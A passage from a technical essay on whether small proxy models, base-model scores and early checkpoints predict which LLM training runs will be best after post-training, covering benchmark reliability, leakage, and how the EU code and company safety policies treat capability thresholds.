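*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) got better results from models of that smallest size. It fitted a formula to 512 of them, each trained on a different mixture, and used it to rank new mixtures. Even the simplest formula's rankings correlated with the actual rankings at 1 million, 60 million and 1 billion parameters, with a rho of about 0.88 to 0.90. Fitting one formula to hundreds of models averages out much of their individual noise, which may explain the better results.

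Reflection AI, by contrast, found little signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters (those used for each token). It was refining a recipe for a much larger model and looking for gains of a few per cent. The DataDecide datasets differ far more from one another, so a much weaker signal is enough to rank them.

Its procedure tests each change on a series of models from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. For each size, the company calculates compute efficiency:

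compute efficiency = compute the old recipe would need to reach the same loss / compute used.

A value of 1.2 means that the old recipe would need 20% more compute. The company treats differences of up to 5% as noise and accepts a change if it reliably improves efficiency across sizes without harming stability or task scores. Comparing efficiency across sizes also gives some warning of a crossing. If efficiency falls from 1.3 to 1.2 and then 1.1 as the models grow, the advantage may be gone at full size.

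### Beyond one billion parameters

The final model, Beam, has 23.4 billion active parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took about 4,700 times the compute of a DataDecide target model. The 80% figure comes from predictions between 150 million and 1 billion parameters, a step that increases compute only about 50-fold. Two curves that converge slowly can keep their order over a 50-fold increase in compute but cross during a much larger one.

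Some abilities are also missing from small models. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems rose steadily during training in larger models, but was noisy and drifted downwards in a 1-billion-parameter model. Their rBridge scores from the small model tracked the progress of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters much better than the small model's accuracy did. But those tests compared different amounts of training on one dataset. Their only test of whether the relationship transferred to a second dataset used a 7-billion-parameter target.

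Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown their metrics can choose data for hard reasoning, because no collection like DataDecide exists for such tasks. The evidence therefore best supports using small proxies to discard clearly worse datasets. The remaining candidates need to be compared on larger models, which for hard mathematics must be large enough to solve some of the problems.

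## Whether a ranking survives post-training

A small proxy can at best predict how base models will rank, but most people use models only after post-training, which can change the order again. In the MaP experiment with 12 small models, half of the pairs switched order after identical fine-tuning when the base ranking came from single answers.

Some of these changes in ranking occur because post-training removes habits such as continuing to write after the answer is complete. Others involve abilities that tests of base models cannot reveal. For example, base models rarely produce the tool commands that a coding agent needs, so nearly all of them score zero on agent tests, even though some are much closer than others to being able to do the work. Models also differ in how much they gain from the same post-training.

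The order changes more easily among similar models. Suppose that the gain from post-training varies between models with a standard deviation of 2 points and is unrelated to the base score. The correlation between base and final scores is then

σ_base / √(σ_base² + σ_gain²).

Suppose post-training changes each model's score by an amount that is independent of its base score and has a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation between base and post-trained scores is then 0.98 in a pool whose base scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but 0.45 among checkpoints whose base scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. Base scores can therefore be a poor guide to which of two similar checkpoints to post-train.

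### Present score, potential and speed of learning

A base model's present score is what it gets on a test now. Its potential is the score it would reach after a particular kind and amount of post-training, and its speed of learning is how fast the score rises as that amount grows. In *No Second Run* (2026), SII and Xinxu AI describe the training of 801, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them for each token. They combine the starting level and the speed in a measure called learning aptitude. They fine-tune several base models on the same data from one subject, test each model at intervals, and fit the line

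s(N) = b + k log₁₀(N / N₀).

N is the amount of data so far and N₀ the amount at the first test. The score at that first test is b, and k is the gain for each tenfold increase in data. To reach a target score s*, a model needs

N* = N₀ × 10^((s* − b) / k).

Suppose model A has b = 50 and k = 4, while model B has b = 46 and k = 8. B matches A at 10 times the initial amount of data, N₀. Below that amount A is the better choice, so which model has more potential depends on the budget. To reach a score of 58, A needs 100 times N₀ and B needs 32 times. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the slope. If A's slope is really 5, A needs only 40 times N₀ to reach 58, and most of B's advantage disappears.

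Scores after post-training are easier to predict than gains, because models that start strong tend to stay strong. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) shows this for individual problems, using 18 post-trained versions of two small mathematics models. Largely the same competition problems improved across independent training runs, so the gains were not random. But measures available before post-training, such as the starting model's success rate, explained only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in gains for the two models, compared with 54% and 58% for final accuracy. The gains also depended heavily on the starting model. On problems that both models sometimes solved, their gains had a correlation of 0.25.

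Another group's run from the same starting model predicted a new run's gains better than any measure taken from the starting model itself. The other run's gains correlated with the new run's at 0.52 for one starting model and 0.34 for the other, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for the best measure of the starting model. The first developer to post-train a base model has no such run to use.

### A run that seemed to stall

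To see whether pretraining was still helping, the 801 team fine-tuned a copy of each of 23 checkpoints on a small dataset of mathematics, science, code and instructions, a method they call Tiny-SFT. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens of pretraining, the average base score stayed near 61, but the score after fine-tuning rose from 65.3 to 66.8. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the base score was flat again, while the fine-tuned score rose from 70.5 to 72.9. Someone watching only the base scores might have stopped the run or changed a recipe that was working.

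Base scores also put the checkpoints in a different order from tuned scores. The published figures make it possible to compare them with a much simpler rule, which ignores the base tests and ranks later checkpoints higher:

| Pretraining tokens | Checkpoints | Rho between base and tuned score | Rho between training step and tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 to 7 trillion | 13 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 7.5 to 11.5 trillion | 10 | 0.44 | 0.96 |

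In both parts of the run, the last checkpoint was the best after fine-tuning. The base scores were misleading, but assuming that more training helps would have led to the right choice. That assumption does not help in choosing between different runs or detecting a fault.

Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of benchmarks rather than from fine-tuning, because the base scores come from 22 benchmarks and the tuned scores from a different set of 13. The team also fine-tuned each checkpoint with only one random seed, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints are weak evidence that one is better.

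The base scores also depended on the set-up. On HumanEval, the highest-scoring method changed during the run. *No Second Run* therefore recommends testing each checkpoint with every available method (probability scoring and prompts with or without solved examples) and keeping the highest score on each benchmark. This reduces the risk of missing an ability that one format hides, but it can also put a break in the training curve, as *OLMES* does.

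The comparison with other developers' models was more stable. As a base model, 801 beat Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning but trailed the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and it kept this position after all four models had the same fine-tuning.

### Earlier checkpoints that finish ahead

More pretraining doesn't always produce a better model to tune. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of two model families on short puzzles in which copying a pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one, the answers to the solved examples run 1, 2, 3, and the model must work out 68 − 60. A model that continues the series answers 4 instead of 8. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81% on this puzzle after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on common datasets stayed stable. Merging five checkpoints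 made the swings smaller but did not remove them.

The team then post-trained two OLMo 3 checkpoints, one from 4.5 trillion tokens with consistently high puzzle scores and one from 4.9 trillion with low scores. After identical training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA and the later one 29.8%. After general post-training, the earlier checkpoint was more robust (53% against 21%) to attacks in which the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer. The earlier checkpoint also generalised better than the final pretraining checkpoint.

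The GPQA gap is fairly large. By Wang's rule of thumb for shared questions, its standard error is about 2.2 points on the full set of 448 questions, or 3.3 on the 198-question Diamond subset. But Wen and colleagues chose the two checkpoints because their puzzle scores were extreme. The experiment shows that checkpoints from one healthy run can respond very differently to post-training. It is much weaker evidence that puzzle scores would usually identify the better of two checkpoints, especially because a checkpoint that did well on one version of a puzzle often did badly on another.

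These results conflict less with those for 801 than they seem to. Wen and colleagues found that further pretraining improved performance on the kind of task the post-training covered, but not on other tasks. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports a similar pattern in checkpoints fine-tuned on one chat dataset. Loss on held-out text from that dataset fell steadily with further pretraining, but loss on a different chat dataset levelled off or rose slightly. The tuned scores of 801 may have kept rising partly because Tiny-SFT covered the subjects the team tested.

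### Equal scores that separate later

Post-training usually has several stages, and models that score alike after one may score differently after the next. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly pretrained model and finished pretraining each on a different 500 million tokens, at most 1% of the model's pretraining. After identical fine-tuning, all six scored within about a point of one another on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general capability. The next stage was also identical for all six, but their scores ended far apart, both when that stage used reinforcement learning and when it used a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. A short fine-tuning test such as Tiny-SFT would have missed the difference.

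The best fine-tuned model can even be the worst start for reinforcement learning. A common method, GRPO, has the model answer each problem several times and rewards answers that beat the average of their group. If each of *g* answers is right with probability *p*, the variance that drives learning is

*p*(1 − *p*)(*g* − 1) / *g*.

With eight answers, this is 0.22 when *p* is 50% but only 0.04 when *p* is 5%. At 5%, all eight answers are wrong in 66% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Long fine-tuning can cause the same problem by making a model's repeated answers nearly identical.

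Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested whether rankings survive reinforcement learning by first fine-tuning models for between one and almost six passes through the data. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the best pass@10 after reinforcement learning fell steadily from 81% to 48% as the fine-tuning got longer. Versions with higher single-answer scores before reinforcement learning tended to score lower after it.

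In other cases a lead survives. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared a base model with a version given an extra stage of training before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the version with extra training led 63.2% to 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and after 20 steps of reinforcement learning it still led 63.0% to 60.4%. Twenty steps are too few to raise either score, and the experiment used one seed, so it shows only that the lead did not disappear early in reinforcement learning.

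### Telling good answers from flawed ones

Post-training every candidate is expensive, so several groups have looked for a score that developers can measure on the base model alone. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes RuDE, which tests whether a base model can recognise a good answer before it can write one. For each question, one strong model writes an answer that meets every criterion on a checklist, and another checks it. RuDE pairs this answer with one of similar length that breaks one to five of the criteria. The base model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the good answer the higher probability.

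The dataset has 28,683 pairs covering medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. Li and colleagues tested 16 base models on it, with 4 billion to a trillion parameters, and found that the results correlated with the scores of the developers' own post-trained versions (Pearson's r above 0.9). MMLU and similar knowledge tests correlated only weakly with later performance on a medical benchmark.

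Model size could explain much of the correlation. Ranking the 16 models by total parameters gives a rho of 0.92 with their average RuDE scores, and larger models generally do better after post-training too. Developers with better base models probably also have better post-training methods. But the weak result for MMLU suggests that RuDE measures something more than size, since larger models tend to do better on MMLU as well. Comparing models of equal size would be a fairer test.

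Some scores are also strange. Guessing should give 50%, but Gemma3-4B scored 37.9% on the legal and financial pairs, even in the easiest version, which has five flaws. With over 4,500 pairs, chance cannot explain this. The set-up let models write long outputs, so some outputs may have contained no readable choice. If so, RuDE partly measures habits that post-training removes.

Li and colleagues also trained three of the base models themselves, using the same reinforcement learning on medical questions. Qwen2.5-14B finished first, Qwen3-4B second and Qwen2.5-7B third, the order RuDE predicted. Ranking by size would have reversed the last two. This is useful evidence, but a random order of three models would match one time in six.

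### The decisive step in a coding task

RuDE relies on a language model to judge which answer is better, but for coding agents, software tests can replace that judgement. *Before They Can Solve* uses recordings in which a leading model repaired software. It replays each recording and runs the software's tests after every code change to find the decisive step, which is the first one after which the tests pass. The base model then reads everything before that step. Its score, called Decisive-Action BPB, is the bits per byte it assigns to the recorded action at that step, so lower is better. The base model never has to operate the tools, and the score excludes the formatting of the tool command. On one set of recordings, Nemotron-3-Nano scored 0.149 and Qwen-3.5-35B scored 0.092. For a 100-byte action, that difference means Qwen gave the recorded action about 50 times as much probability as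 Nemotron did.

The team compared ten base models with the scores of their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. Using recordings from another benchmark, DeepSWE, they obtained these correlations:

| Test of the base model | Rho with the post-trained score |
|---|---|
| Decisive-Action BPB | 0.964 |
| Bits per byte over every step | 0.915 |
| RepoBench XFirst (completing code in a repository) | 0.830 |
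| MBPP | 0.091 |
| HumanEval | −0.394 |

With only ten models, small differences mean little. Restricting the measure to the decisive step corrected the order of two pairs of models, which accounts for the rise from 0.915 to 0.964. The negative value for HumanEval is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The team also tried several measures and sources of recordings on the same ten models, so the best result is probably somewhat too high.

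Like other bits-per-byte scores, this one leaves out wrong answers, so the team added two tests. In one, the model chose between the successful action and three that failed, with all four in the prompt. Rho was 0.867 when the model could reason first, and 0.665 when the team instead took the action with the lowest bits per byte. In the other, the model wrote its own continuations from the decisive step, and the software's tests checked them. Rho was 0.952 with 16 attempts, but this takes much more computing than reading a recorded action.

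Developers' different post-training methods may again have influenced these correlations. The team therefore gave three of the models identical fine-tuning:

| Base model | Decisive-Action BPB | SWE-bench Verified, same fine-tuning | SWE-bench Verified, public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.149 | 28.5% | 38.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.100 | 53.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 0.092 | 61.2% | 69.2% |

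The measure predicted the order correctly, including Qwen's lead over the larger Nemotron-3-Super, so size alone cannot explain the result. Familiarity could also contribute, because a base model that has seen many recordings of coding agents in pretraining will find the recorded actions more predictable. 801's pretraining included 134 billion tokens of agent data, which may raise both this score and later performance. The prediction would still hold as long as the familiarity also helps after post-training.

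### Changing the weights at random

Post-training changes a model's weights, so another approach is to test how the model responds to small random weight changes. *Neural Thickets* (2026) measures the share of these changes that improve a model on a task, which it calls solution density. In large pretrained models, the density was high enough that trying random changes and combining the best resulting models matched standard reinforcement learning methods at equal compute. In untrained models, it was close to zero.

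Robustness, which is how well a model keeps its existing abilities when its weights change, is different from solution density. A model that did not respond to weight changes at all would be perfectly robust but have a solution density of zero. Robustness is still useful. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that pretraining methods that favour robust weights improved performance after post-training in models with 20 to 150 million parameters. Adding a short stage of this kind of pretraining to OLMo-2-1B reduced its loss of existing abilities by 31% after training on mathematics.

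Robustness is fairly easy to measure. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) increased the random changes until a model's loss on held-out text rose by a fixed amount. Across 72 checkpoints with 30 to 600 million parameters, the size of the change needed to produce that rise correlated with a ratio calculated from the checkpoint's correct predictions (rho = 0.83).

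Solution density is harder to use for ranking. About half of all very small random changes improve any smooth score slightly, so the measured density depends on the size of the changes and on how much improvement counts. Density is also much higher in large pretrained models, so a correlation across models of different sizes would be weak evidence that density itself predicts results after post-training. A convincing test would measure density in checkpoints of the same size and similar loss, then post-train them all in the same way.

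### Cost and strength of evidence

| Predictor | Work for each base model | Tested on | Could size explain the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-SFT | Fine-tuning on 6.3 billion tokens, once or twice | 23 checkpoints of one run | No |
| Learning aptitude | Fine-tuning with repeated tests | Different base models | Possibly, if sizes differ |
| RuDE | Judging about 29,000 pairs of answers | 16 models from several families | Largely |
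| Decisive-Action BPB | Reading recorded coding sessions | Ten models from several families | In part |
| Pattern puzzles | Answering short prompts | Mainly two checkpoints of one run | No |
| Random weight changes | Testing many altered copies | Models of various sizes | Yes, for solution density |

Fine-tuning the 23 checkpoints of 801 used roughly 230 billion tokens in all, about 2% as many as pretraining. RuDE requires a model to read some 350 million tokens, which takes about a fiftieth of the compute of one pass of Tiny-SFT. Decisive-Action BPB also needs no training, but someone has to obtain the recordings and rerun the tests after each change. The developer can then reuse the recordings for every checkpoint.

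A low-compute predictor must also do better than perplexity, which agreed fairly well with the tuned rankings in the train-before-test study. A developer comparing runs of the same size could use one of the low-compute measures to discard the clearly weaker ones, then give the rest the same short post-training. That trial should include some reinforcement learning if the final recipe does, because differences between Lu and colleagues' branches appeared only after fine-tuning.

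## What a stable ranking does not show

Suppose that one training run leads its rivals at every checkpoint, on long tests with a fixed set-up, and still leads after a short trial of post-training. The developer will naturally conclude that it produces the better model. The step from "this ranking is stable" to "this model is better" depends on four premises:

1. The ranking repeats when someone measures it again.
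2. A ranking that repeats reflects a real difference between the models, since chance alone would rarely give the same order every time.
3. The difference is in the quality the developer cares about.
4. The test played no part in producing the model that leads on it.

Maynez and colleagues mainly recommend choosing metrics that rank models consistently, and the smallest test set that does so. They list as a limitation their assumption that better scores on their tasks lead to more useful models. They write that earlier work supported this assumption, but they did not know whether it held for the much wider range of uses that ChatGPT had opened up.

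### Ranking models by the length of their answers

Suppose three models write summaries that average 30, 40 and 50 words, each with a standard deviation of 10 words. A metric that counts words will rank them in the same order on practically any 500 articles, because the averages differ by at least 10 words and the standard error of each difference is about 0.6 words. The ranking reflects a real difference in length, but it does not show which model writes the best summaries.

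Most metrics reward a mixture of quality and other things. Write a model's score as

score = *q* + *b* + *e*,

where *q* is its quality, *b* is the metric's bias for or against it, and *e* is sampling error. If the three are unrelated across models,

reliability = (σ_q² + σ_b²) / (σ_q² + σ_b² + σ_e²),

validity = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_b² + σ_e²).

Reliability is the correlation between scores from two separate samples of questions, and validity is the correlation between score and quality. Bias raises reliability exactly as quality does. With normally distributed values, a correlation of *r* means that two rankings agree on a share 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π of pairs. Suppose the variances of *q*, *b* and *e* are 1, 3 and 1 on a test with 500 examples:

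| Test examples | Reliability | Validity | Pairs in the same order on a second sample | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 80% | 65% |
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 93% | 66% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% | 67% |

With ten times as many examples, the ranking looks far more trustworthy but is hardly more accurate. The developer can measure how often the order repeats but not how often it is right. Adding a second metric helps only if its biases differ from those of the first, and automatic metrics have many biases in common.

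### Agreement that comes from general strength

A developer who suspects a bias can check the ranking against a different test. *Gold vs. Translation* shows that such a check may prove little. The study compared machine translations of MMLU with tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages, using 29 instruction-tuned models with under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters.

| Test written in the language | Tau with translated MMLU | Extra variance explained, in points | Evidence for the extra |
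|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 12.8 | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4 | Robust |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.87 | 7.6 | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes | 0.85 | 4.1 | Robust |
| Danish citizenship tests | 0.82 | 0.9 | Marginal |
| Estonian exam questions | 0.72 | 5.9 | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5 | None |

About 95% of the questions in the Danish citizenship tests depend on local or cultural knowledge, and MMLU has no real counterpart to them. Yet the two benchmarks rank about 91% of model pairs in the same order. Knowing the answers to MMLU's questions can hardly help with questions about Danish society and history, so the rankings probably agree because larger and better-trained models know more in general.

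To separate general strength from a more specific connection, the study fitted two equations for each test:

native score = *a* + *b*₁ log(parameters) + *b*₂ (reading score),

native score = *a* + *b*₁ log(parameters) + *b*₂ (reading score) + *b*₃ (translated MMLU score).

The reading score comes from a comprehension test in the same language. The table's third column shows how much more variance in native scores the second equation explains. For the Danish tests, the improvement was tiny, and it was no longer statistically significant when the team left out any one of three model families. For the test of facts about Sweden, it was not significant even with all the models included. That test is also the only one in which models write their own answers, so its format, as well as its content, may explain the result.

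Tau does not predict this improvement well, since seven of the 21 pairs of tests are in a different order in the two columns. But a small improvement can also mean that there was little variance left to explain. On the Estonian school exams, size and reading score already accounted for 95.4% of the variance, and translated MMLU explained about half of the rest.

Model size and a single reading test measure general strength imprecisely, so adding almost any other test should improve the prediction, even one with no specific connection to the native test. The team partly addressed this weakness by adding each model's English MMLU score to both equations, and translated MMLU still significantly improved the prediction for six of the seven tests.

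Runs of the same size differ less in general strength, so when we compare them, the extra variance explained is a better guide than tau to how useful one test is as a check on another.

Doubts about validity extend beyond translated tests. *Gold vs. Translation* cites a 2025 review of 445 language model benchmarks that found widespread problems that may keep the benchmarks from measuring what they are meant to.

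### Tests that helped to choose the winner

Even a valid test becomes weaker evidence once the developer has used it to make a choice. Suppose 20 candidate datasets produce 20 models that would all score 60% on an unlimited supply of questions, and each measured score has a standard error of 1.5 points. The highest of the 20 scores will average 62.8%. If the models' answers do not vary, repeating the test on the same questions will put the same model first every time, but that model will average 60% on new questions.

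Real datasets differ, so picking the winner usually brings some gain. If the true scores and the errors are normally distributed,

expected true lead = measured lead × σ_true² / (σ_true² + σ_error²),

with both leads measured from the average of all the candidates. If true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will lead the average by 3.4 points on the test but by only 1.0 point in truth. Choosing it was still a good decision, but its score exaggerates the benefit more than threefold.

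A checkpoint selected by ROUGE may have scored well partly through luck and partly because ROUGE is biased toward its kind of output. Testing it on new questions corrects for the luck, but if ROUGE also scores the final test, the checkpoint will tend to keep the advantage it got from the bias.

The problem grows when a developer uses the same benchmark to choose the data filter, the mixture, the learning rate and the checkpoint. Each choice can favour whatever suits that benchmark, including its format. The final score on it then partly reflects those choices, so an independent check requires a test that influenced none of them.

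### Leaked questions

A ranking can also be stable but wrong because test questions got into the training data. Suppose a model was trained on 20% of a benchmark's questions and their answers, and it gets all of these right and 60% of the rest. It will score 68% and rank above a better model that was trained on none of the questions and scores 65%. Random subsets of the benchmark will also contain about 20% leaked questions, so resampling will tend to produce the same wrong order, and larger samples will produce it more consistently.

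Maynez and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell ability from memorisation without access to a model's training data. Outsiders therefore often have to compare a model's scores on old and new questions. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A company blog post, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, compares this with the model's score of 39.0% on a version rebuilt with software vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

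Leakage could explain part of the 61-point difference, because older vulnerabilities often have public descriptions and sometimes working attack code. But the new vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, and the test was rebuilt because the old version no longer separated models. The two scores therefore show that the old test is no longer useful, but not why. Testing a model whose training ended before either set of vulnerabilities became public could help settle this. If that model also did much worse on the new version, difficulty would be the more likely explanation.

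The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits companies that sign the code not to train on the test runs of independent external evaluators without permission. This rule addresses one narrow form of leakage and does not cover public benchmarks, whose questions can reach the training data through ordinary web pages.

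### Order and level

A developer sometimes needs to know whether a model can do a particular task, such as breaking into a company's network or handling an insurance claim unsupervised, but a ranking does not show this. Three checkpoints with success rates of 1%, 2% and 3% have the same ranking as three with rates of 30%, 60% and 95%, so ranks alone cannot distinguish the two training runs.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an example. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model must break into without human help. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), nobody had deliberately planted a way in, and the network's design had gone through a security review. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra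 succeeded in every completed run.

The security company Irregular compared two of the same models on shorter challenges, with these average success rates in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
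| AISI: Zero Energy | No successes | Every completed run |

GPT-6 Astra ranks first in every row, so the four rankings agree perfectly. But the order does not show that one model could take over the network and the other had never managed it. A reader would not infer this difference from the 6-point gap in simulated network attacks either.

One reason may be that a long attack fails if any essential step fails. If an attack takes 20 independent steps, a model that succeeds at each step 85% of the time will complete 4% of attacks, and one that succeeds 99% of the time will complete 82%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these figures only illustrate how a modest improvement at each step can greatly increase the share of attacks completed.

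Measurements of a model's level of performance are also uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The Wilson interval reaches down to 76%, so the true success rate could be well below 100%. The test conditions also favoured the models, because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a set-up error gave them extra starting access. Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because a model that failed, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, might have succeeded with more time or better tools.

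Evaluators can also agree on how models rank but describe their level of ability differently. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while AISI reported that the model had compromised a network with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier range. Both statements may be true, depending on what counts as hardened.

### What safety rules require during training

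The EU code requires its signatories to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life, including during training. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute or a stage of development. Each company chooses its own trigger points and justifies them in its safety framework. The company must also carry out a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market.

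The decision to continue developing a model or to release it depends mainly on the model's level of capability. For each major risk, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin, partly because tests may not bring out everything a model can do. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must deal with it before continuing development or release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies decide for themselves how much risk to accept, but that setting the tiers in advance stops them from moving the limit when a release is near.

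The code exempts companies from applying its security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This rule is easy to apply if the company's model is worse at everything. But if it is worse overall and better at cyberattacks, an overall ranking would support an exemption in the case where theft of the model could do the most harm. The rule would be safer if companies had to compare the models separately for each risk.

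Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also defines its thresholds as levels, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, but the timing of its analyses also depends partly on comparisons between models, because it publishes an extra one if it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed. The schedule depends on the calendar and the use of models, not on stages of a training run.

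One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, can be met if overall capability advances at twice the earlier rate. If normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, the doubled rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase. A ranking shows only that each model is better than the last, and a single capability level cannot show a rate either. Measuring the rate requires something like the capability indices, on which the distance between models is meaningful.

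OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to training and evaluation. Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed one level lower, but that alone would not have justified these steps, because developers expect almost every new model to outperform the last. OpenAI's rule was also cautious, since the company acted before it had shown that Astra met the threshold.

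### When the order is enough

Most decisions during training are choices between options, such as two datasets, and do not involve a threshold. Stability is useful here because an unreliable test cannot be valid. By the formulas above,

validity ≤ √reliability,

so a test with a reliability of 0.2 can have a correlation with quality of at most 0.45. Checking reliability does not require knowing which model is really better, which makes it a practical way to discard bad tests before looking for evidence of validity.

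Bias also cancels out of a comparison if it affects both models equally, as when a metric favors longer answers but both models' answers are the same length. In the earlier example, bias varied more between models than quality did, and even an unlimited test ordered only 67% of pairs correctly. If differences in bias were half as large as differences in quality, it would order 85% correctly. That may be good enough for choosing between two similar datasets, especially since a wrong choice between nearly equal options does little harm.

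The biases may not cancel even when models share an architecture and a training recipe. The six Norwegian models from Qian and colleagues shared both, yet two set-ups ranked them largely in reverse order. The change a developer is testing may also alter something the metric rewards. For example, if one dataset contains more long articles, the model trained on it may write longer summaries. The developer can compare the average length of the two models' outputs, then score them again after cutting them to the same length. If one model's lead disappears, it probably came from length.
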